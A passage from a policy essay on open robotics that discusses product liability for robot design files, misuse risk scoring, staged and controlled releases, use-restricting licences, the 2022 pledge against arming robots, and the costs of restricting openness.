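The directive counts software and digital manufacturing files as products. Digital manufacturing files contain the information a machine needs to make a physical object automatically, and the preamble gives the example of a defective CAD file for a 3D-printed object. The preamble does not count information as a product, and it classes "the mere source code of software" as information. A file can therefore be a product in Europe while a US court is still deciding whether it is speech.

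Volunteers have two protections. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption covers only software, but a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, both of which the directive defines as commercial acts. This second rule should protect a person who shares printable parts as a hobby, and also a hobbyist who builds a robot for private use, even though the builder counts as a manufacturer under the directive.

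An activity can be "commercial" even if no money changes hands. A company that gives files away to promote its kits may well be acting commercially, and so may a project that collects users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. A company that builds free software into a robot it sells is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

### A robot falls on a neighbour

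Suppose a hobbyist builds a walking robot from files that a stranger posted for free. During a test in a shared driveway, the robot falls on a neighbour and breaks her wrist.

In the EU, her best claim is against the hobbyist who built the robot, under national law. In Germany she would usually have to show that the builder was careless. That might be easy if the builder tested the robot close to other people or had no power cutoff within reach. Hugging Face tells builders of its humanoid to have one within reach. Skipping the risk assessment that the Machinery Regulation requires would also weaken the builder's position. In France she might not need to prove carelessness, because French law makes people responsible for harm done by things in their keeping.

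Her claim against the stranger is much weaker. The Product Liability Directive probably doesn't help her, since the stranger shared the files as a hobby. She could still argue under national law that the stranger was negligent, but she would have to show that a mistake in the files caused the fall. The cause might instead be a loose screw, weak plastic or a control model that the hobbyist had retrained. The stranger may also be anonymous or live on another continent.

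The result would be similar in California. People there owe others ordinary care, so the hobbyist would have to pay for harm caused by carelessness. The state also holds companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but only if they are in the business of supplying such products, and neither the hobbyist nor the stranger is.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat published information as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. The Third Circuit has compared gun files to such charts. If courts treat robot files the same way, designers who supply the files commercially could face more liability as well as more regulation.

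The neighbour's position improves if a company is involved. The table shows what she would generally have to prove against each party, besides her injury and its cause.

| Party | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who built the robot | carelessness in Germany, perhaps not in France | carelessness |
| Stranger who shared the files | usually carelessness | carelessness |
| Company that sold the kit | a defect in the kit | a defect in the kit |
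| Company that made a faulty actuator | a defect in the actuator | a defect in the actuator |

If the actuator came from outside the EU, she could also claim against the company that imported it. EU courts can order a company to disclose technical evidence, and can presume a defect if the case is too complex for her to prove one. Neither rule helps her against the hobbyist or the stranger.

Open licences usually say that the designer accepts no liability. That may limit a claim by the hobbyist, who accepted the licence, but the neighbour never agreed to it. Her chance of being paid often depends on whether the hobbyist has insurance or savings. In this case the existing rules are fairly clear about the hobbyist's responsibility, and the difficulty is proving why the robot fell. Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous machines will need new rules on who is responsible.

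### Do rules on use deter people?

Rules on use barely affect lawful builders. A ban on robots fitted with weapons, unlike a ban on possessing design files, would not affect a teacher with ten SO-101 robot arms. Rules on use also cover a closed commercial robot that someone has fitted with a weapon, which restrictions on open files could not.

Prosecutors can act before an attack, as Kelley never carried out his plan. In 2024 the Justice Department also charged Skyler Philippi with attempting to use a drone loaded with explosives against an energy facility in Tennessee, a plot it describes as disrupted. But the government chose to mention these cases, and they don't show how many plots it misses.

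If arming a robot were an offence, police could act even earlier. The armed machine would be most of the evidence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove a plan to hurt someone. This is the main advantage of the Massachusetts bill over section 363.

Critics can reply that none of this will stop a determined attacker. Somebody willing to risk a life sentence for murder will not worry about a $25,000 fine. The fine is more likely to deter a person who mounts a flamethrower on a drone to make a video. Deterring that person is worthwhile, but it addresses a smaller danger.

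Laws on how drones are used have not kept them away from federal prisons. Reports of drones there rose from 23 in 2018 to 479 in 2024, although registration was compulsory throughout and smuggling contraband was already a crime. Some of the increase is due to better detection, since the prison service installed detection equipment at 64 of its 121 facilities in that period. Even so, smugglers evidently thought the risk was worth taking, perhaps because the pilot can stand well outside the fence.

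Remote ID does not identify a pilot who leaves it off. It can still help police if most people comply, because a drone flying near a stadium without broadcasting then deserves more attention than one with a registered owner. For now, a missing signal is less informative, because the drone may belong to somebody who never bought a module. The FAA could make it more informative by making modules cheap and explaining the rule in the forums and manuals that home builders use.

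Liability mostly affects companies that a court can find, as do California's civil suits over gun files. A company will check its files more carefully if it may have to pay for a defect, but the new directive largely exempts volunteers. Some companies might respond to liability by keeping their files private, which would leave builders with less reliable designs. It is too early to know whether they will.

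Liu warns that governments may learn what robots are doing only after the effects have set in. How much that delay matters depends on the size of the harm. Compensation can make up fairly well for a broken wrist, and a fine may persuade a careless pilot to stop. But if one person could send out dozens of armed machines at once, a penalty afterwards would be little protection, and police would have to find that person while the machines were still being built.

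## What can designers, repositories and universities do without new law?

Robot designers can withhold the parts of their work that are easiest to misuse, and the websites that host their files can check who downloads them. These measures can delay misuse and make it less convenient, but they rarely prevent it, because anyone else who can do the same work is free to publish it.

Roboticists get little help in deciding what to hold back. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, an arms-control researcher in Stockholm, compare robotics with biology and nuclear research, where strict rules cover some experiments and their publication. Robotics has no such rules, and few engineering students learn about misuse in their degree. Righetti and Boulanin still think closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and they want roboticists to set their own limits,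 partly so that governments don't impose worse ones.

### Scoring a release before publishing it

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that a laboratory first estimate how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood depends partly on how mature the work is, since a tested software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. It also depends on how the work is released. A public code repository reaches more people than a paper behind a paywall, but even experts may struggle to reuse code that has no documentation. The severity of the harm depends on who or what would suffer, how widely and how often.

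The laboratory then rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

A low-risk release needs few or no precautions. A medium-risk release needs measures to reduce the risk, and a high-risk one needs drastic measures, which can include not publishing. The matrix's caption contradicts its grid for the scores 3 and 6, listing 3 as low risk and 6 as both medium and high.

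A laboratory might want to publish the design and control model of a robot arm that moves boxes in a warehouse. The files are complete and well tested, so they are easy to reuse. But the likelihood of misuse is low, because the arm stands on a fixed base and a person who wants to hurt somebody has many simpler ways to do it. The arm could badly injure a worker but not a crowd, which suggests medium severity. The score is 2, so the laboratory can publish.

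A package that lets one person direct twenty small drones is much harder to score. Most people would rate the severity as high, but reviewers might disagree about the likelihood. One might rate it as medium, because drones are already the robots people misuse most, and get a score of 6. A second might think hardly anyone outside an army could keep twenty drones working, rate it as low, and get 3. A third might expect an extremist group to try it within a year, rate it as high, and get 9. Whether the package needs almost no precautions or should stay private therefore depends on guesses about what strangers can and will do.

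The matrix has other weaknesses. It doesn't define "medium" by a number of injuries or a period of time. Multiplying the ratings can give a frequent minor accident the same score as a rare disaster. The matrix also leaves out marginal risk. If a similar swarm package is already public, a second one adds little danger, but it gets the same score as if it were the first. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the exercise is subjective. They recommend consulting people with different views and explaining the decision publicly. The explanation would probably be more useful than the score, because outsiders could challenge the reasoning.

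### What universities, funders and journals could change

Righetti and Boulanin make four proposals, of which education is the easiest to start. They would put material on misuse into core robotics courses, because students tend to see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. A single lecturer can do this without anyone's agreement, though nobody knows how much it would change what graduates later publish.

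They also want institutions to reward risk assessment. Funders could require an assessment with each application, and journals could treat a serious one as a scientific contribution. Applicants might complete a required assessment without much thought. Awards for good assessments avoid that problem and are simple to set up.

A third proposal is to moderate high-risk material by screening papers before publication and checking who downloads certain code. Professional societies would sort robotics work into risk levels so that most of it would face no checks. Righetti and Boulanin also propose that a committee record real cases of misuse and the technology involved, and these records would help regulators too.

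Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses they refuse to support. This will be slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still disagree about what to prohibit.

### Partial releases in other fields

A laboratory can publish in stages and watch for misuse before releasing more. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019. In August, two graduate students released their own version of the largest one, three months before OpenAI did. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release, so it is hard to say whether the delay prevented any. GPT-2 is a better comparison for robot files that people download and keep than GPT-4, which Righetti and Boulanin also cite as a staged release, because OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers and could still restrict it.

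Controlled access means giving the files only to people the publisher has approved. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. A robot model is usually smaller and just as easy to copy. Approval might still deter casual users, and it would leave a record of who received the files from the publisher.

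Righetti and Boulanin model such checks on gene synthesis, where companies that make DNA to order ask customers who they are and what they intend to do with it. Many companies also compare each order with known dangerous sequences. But in 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. DNA companies at least supply something their customers can't easily make. A code repository has less control, because it holds only a copy of the files and others may exist elsewhere.

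In *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*, Palma (2026) draws the opposite lesson from gene synthesis. Palma, who works at Hugging Face, argues that safety policy belongs at the physical step, because nobody can download motors, batteries or a factory. This argument is reasonable for humanoids but less reassuring for drones, whose parts are cheap and common.

Biology's main preprint servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, screen papers for health and security risks before posting them. Outsiders can't easily tell how many dangerous papers this has stopped, because rejected papers leave no public record. Some screening decisions are also disputed. In October 2022 bioRxiv posted a Boston University study that combined parts of two coronavirus variants. Critics thought the experiment was too dangerous, and the university replied that its safety committee had approved it. Screening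 robotics papers would lead to similar disputes and miss much of the risk, because the usable part of a project is often the code, which researchers post elsewhere.

A laboratory can also leave one function out of what it publishes. The swarm's designers could publish the software that keeps drones from colliding but not the part that follows a moving object. This works best if the missing part is separate from the rest and hard to write. Limits built into a general model are less precise. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) found in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* that a safety instruction reduced helpful robot actions as well as harmful ones.

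### Licences that forbid certain uses

A designer can publish everything under a licence that forbids particular uses, such as weapons or surveillance. These licences are common for AI models. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined the nearly 650,000 models on Hugging Face that had a licence. They found use restrictions on 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. They also studied 308 licences written with an online tool, and found that clauses about death or injury were among the least popular. They suggest this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator physically hurting anyone, and they expect such clauses to become more common as robotics grows.

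Use restrictions, such as a ban on weapons, conflict with the usual definition of open source, which lets people run the software for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The Free Software Foundation, which promotes these freedoms, calls licences with such restrictions unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* (2026). The foundation argues that they give publishers power over users without giving users what they need to understand or control the model.

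Most established robotics software therefore has no such clause. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, said in a statement carried by Robohub that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons.

By 2025, no AI model developer appeared to have sought damages or a court order to enforce a use restriction, although platforms had suspended some accounts. One reason may be that the licences containing these restrictions depend largely on copyright, which may not protect model weights at all. Copyright does protect an autopilot's source code, so a restriction on that code would have a firmer basis. For hardware, copyright generally protects a drawing but not the useful object made from it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that legislators, rather than private companies,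 should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Restrictions also get lost as people pass models on. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes a February 2026 audit of models on Hugging Face with permissive licences, which require little more than credit. The model's notice reached the finished application in only 5.75% of cases. Later users might never see a ban on weapons if it were dropped in the same way.

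A licence might still influence a company whose lawyers read it, but it will hardly deter a terrorist. A company that sells finished robots can also withdraw the warranty, which someone who builds a robot from free files doesn't have. Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, a customer who uses the four-legged robot as a weapon, or to enable one, loses the warranty.

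### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

In October 2022 six organisations promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. In a statement to Axios (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022), the head of Boston Dynamics cited a recent increase in individuals trying to arm robots they had bought.

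The text, which the signatory ANYbotics reproduces as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, also commits the signatories to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. It sets no penalty and appoints nobody to check compliance. The signatories state that they do not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

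Armies have since armed Unitree's robots anyway. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Chinese state television had shown a modified Unitree robot dog firing a mounted assault rifle. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to another model during an exercise. According to ThreatBeat, Unitree has said that its robots are for civilian use and that third parties made all the military modifications. If so, the company may have technically kept its promise. But the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, so the pledge evidently did not reassure the US government.

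Other companies never accepted the same limit. Auterion's *Code of ethics* says the drone-software company will not withhold its technology from democratic institutions. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, has said it doesn't tell its military customers how to use the robots. Holybro's *Code of Conduct*, by contrast, rules out sales of the company's drone parts for weapons or military drones.

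The volunteers who develop the autopilot ArduPilot similarly pledge not to knowingly support its use in weapons, and the project's guidelines forbid AI coding assistants to write code for that purpose. Yet Ukraine used ArduPilot to attack Russian air bases. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member says the developers can do little beyond refusing to support or advertise such projects.

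### What restrictions would cost

Any restriction would reduce the practical benefits of openness, one of which is that laboratories can afford to repeat each other's experiments. The developer of the 3we robot says in *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* that anyone can build one for under $500. Ten would cost about $5,000, compared with $12,000 for ten closed robots at $1,200 each. A laboratory could pay for the open robots from its ordinary budget but might need a grant for the closed ones.

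Published designs also let outsiders check whether a robot is safe. The emergency stop on 3we cuts power to the motors through a physical switch that software can't override. An engineer can confirm this from the circuit diagram, whereas the buyer of a closed robot has to trust the company.

The case that openness improves cybersecurity is weaker than open-source advocates often suggest. OpenUK argues that well-run projects find flaws faster because many people read the code, but this depends on people doing so. Righetti and Boulanin note that most ROS users admit to investing too little in security. They also cite a 2024 attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open program. Open development had let the attacker contribute, although outsiders could examine the attack because the code was public.

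Open designs also make robots easier to repair. If a motion sensor fails, the owner of an open robot can look up the part and replace it, while the owner of a closed one may have to send the whole machine back. Open designs help teachers too, because students can take apart both the software and the hardware. Palma warns that without open designs, universities may have to teach systems they cannot examine.

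Open designs can also reduce dependence on a few suppliers, but the history of cheap robot dogs shows they don't always do so. Ben Katz, then a student at MIT, published a thesis describing the actuators of a small four-legged robot called Mini Cheetah. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies online. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Alex Robey, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Wire China that no American company offers one that an academic laboratory could reasonably afford.

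Publishing the research therefore made robot dogs much cheaper, but it also helped one company, Unitree, dominate the market. Katz still thinks robotics advanced greatly because actuators became easy to buy, and none of the American researchers Martina interviewed wanted to keep such work secret. Other laboratories could use the same published research to develop alternatives, which would be harder if Unitree's designs had come from a private laboratory.

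### When one publisher declines to join

Voluntary limits become less reliable as more groups become able to publish the same thing. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a similar swarm package, and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one will probably publish. If each had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that nobody published would rise to about 90%.

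Laboratories could improve these odds by discussing a risky release with each other first, so that the least worried laboratory hears the others' reasons for concern. A large repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face could also set one rule for thousands of projects. Some designers would move to other sites, as gun designers did, but they might lose contributors and users who report faults.

Restraint is most effective when only one or two groups can do the work and others would need years to catch up. This is true of few open robot designs, because their designers mostly combine known methods with off-the-shelf parts. A highly capable targeting model might be that hard to reproduce, and Ukrainian drone companies already encrypt their targeting models for that reason.
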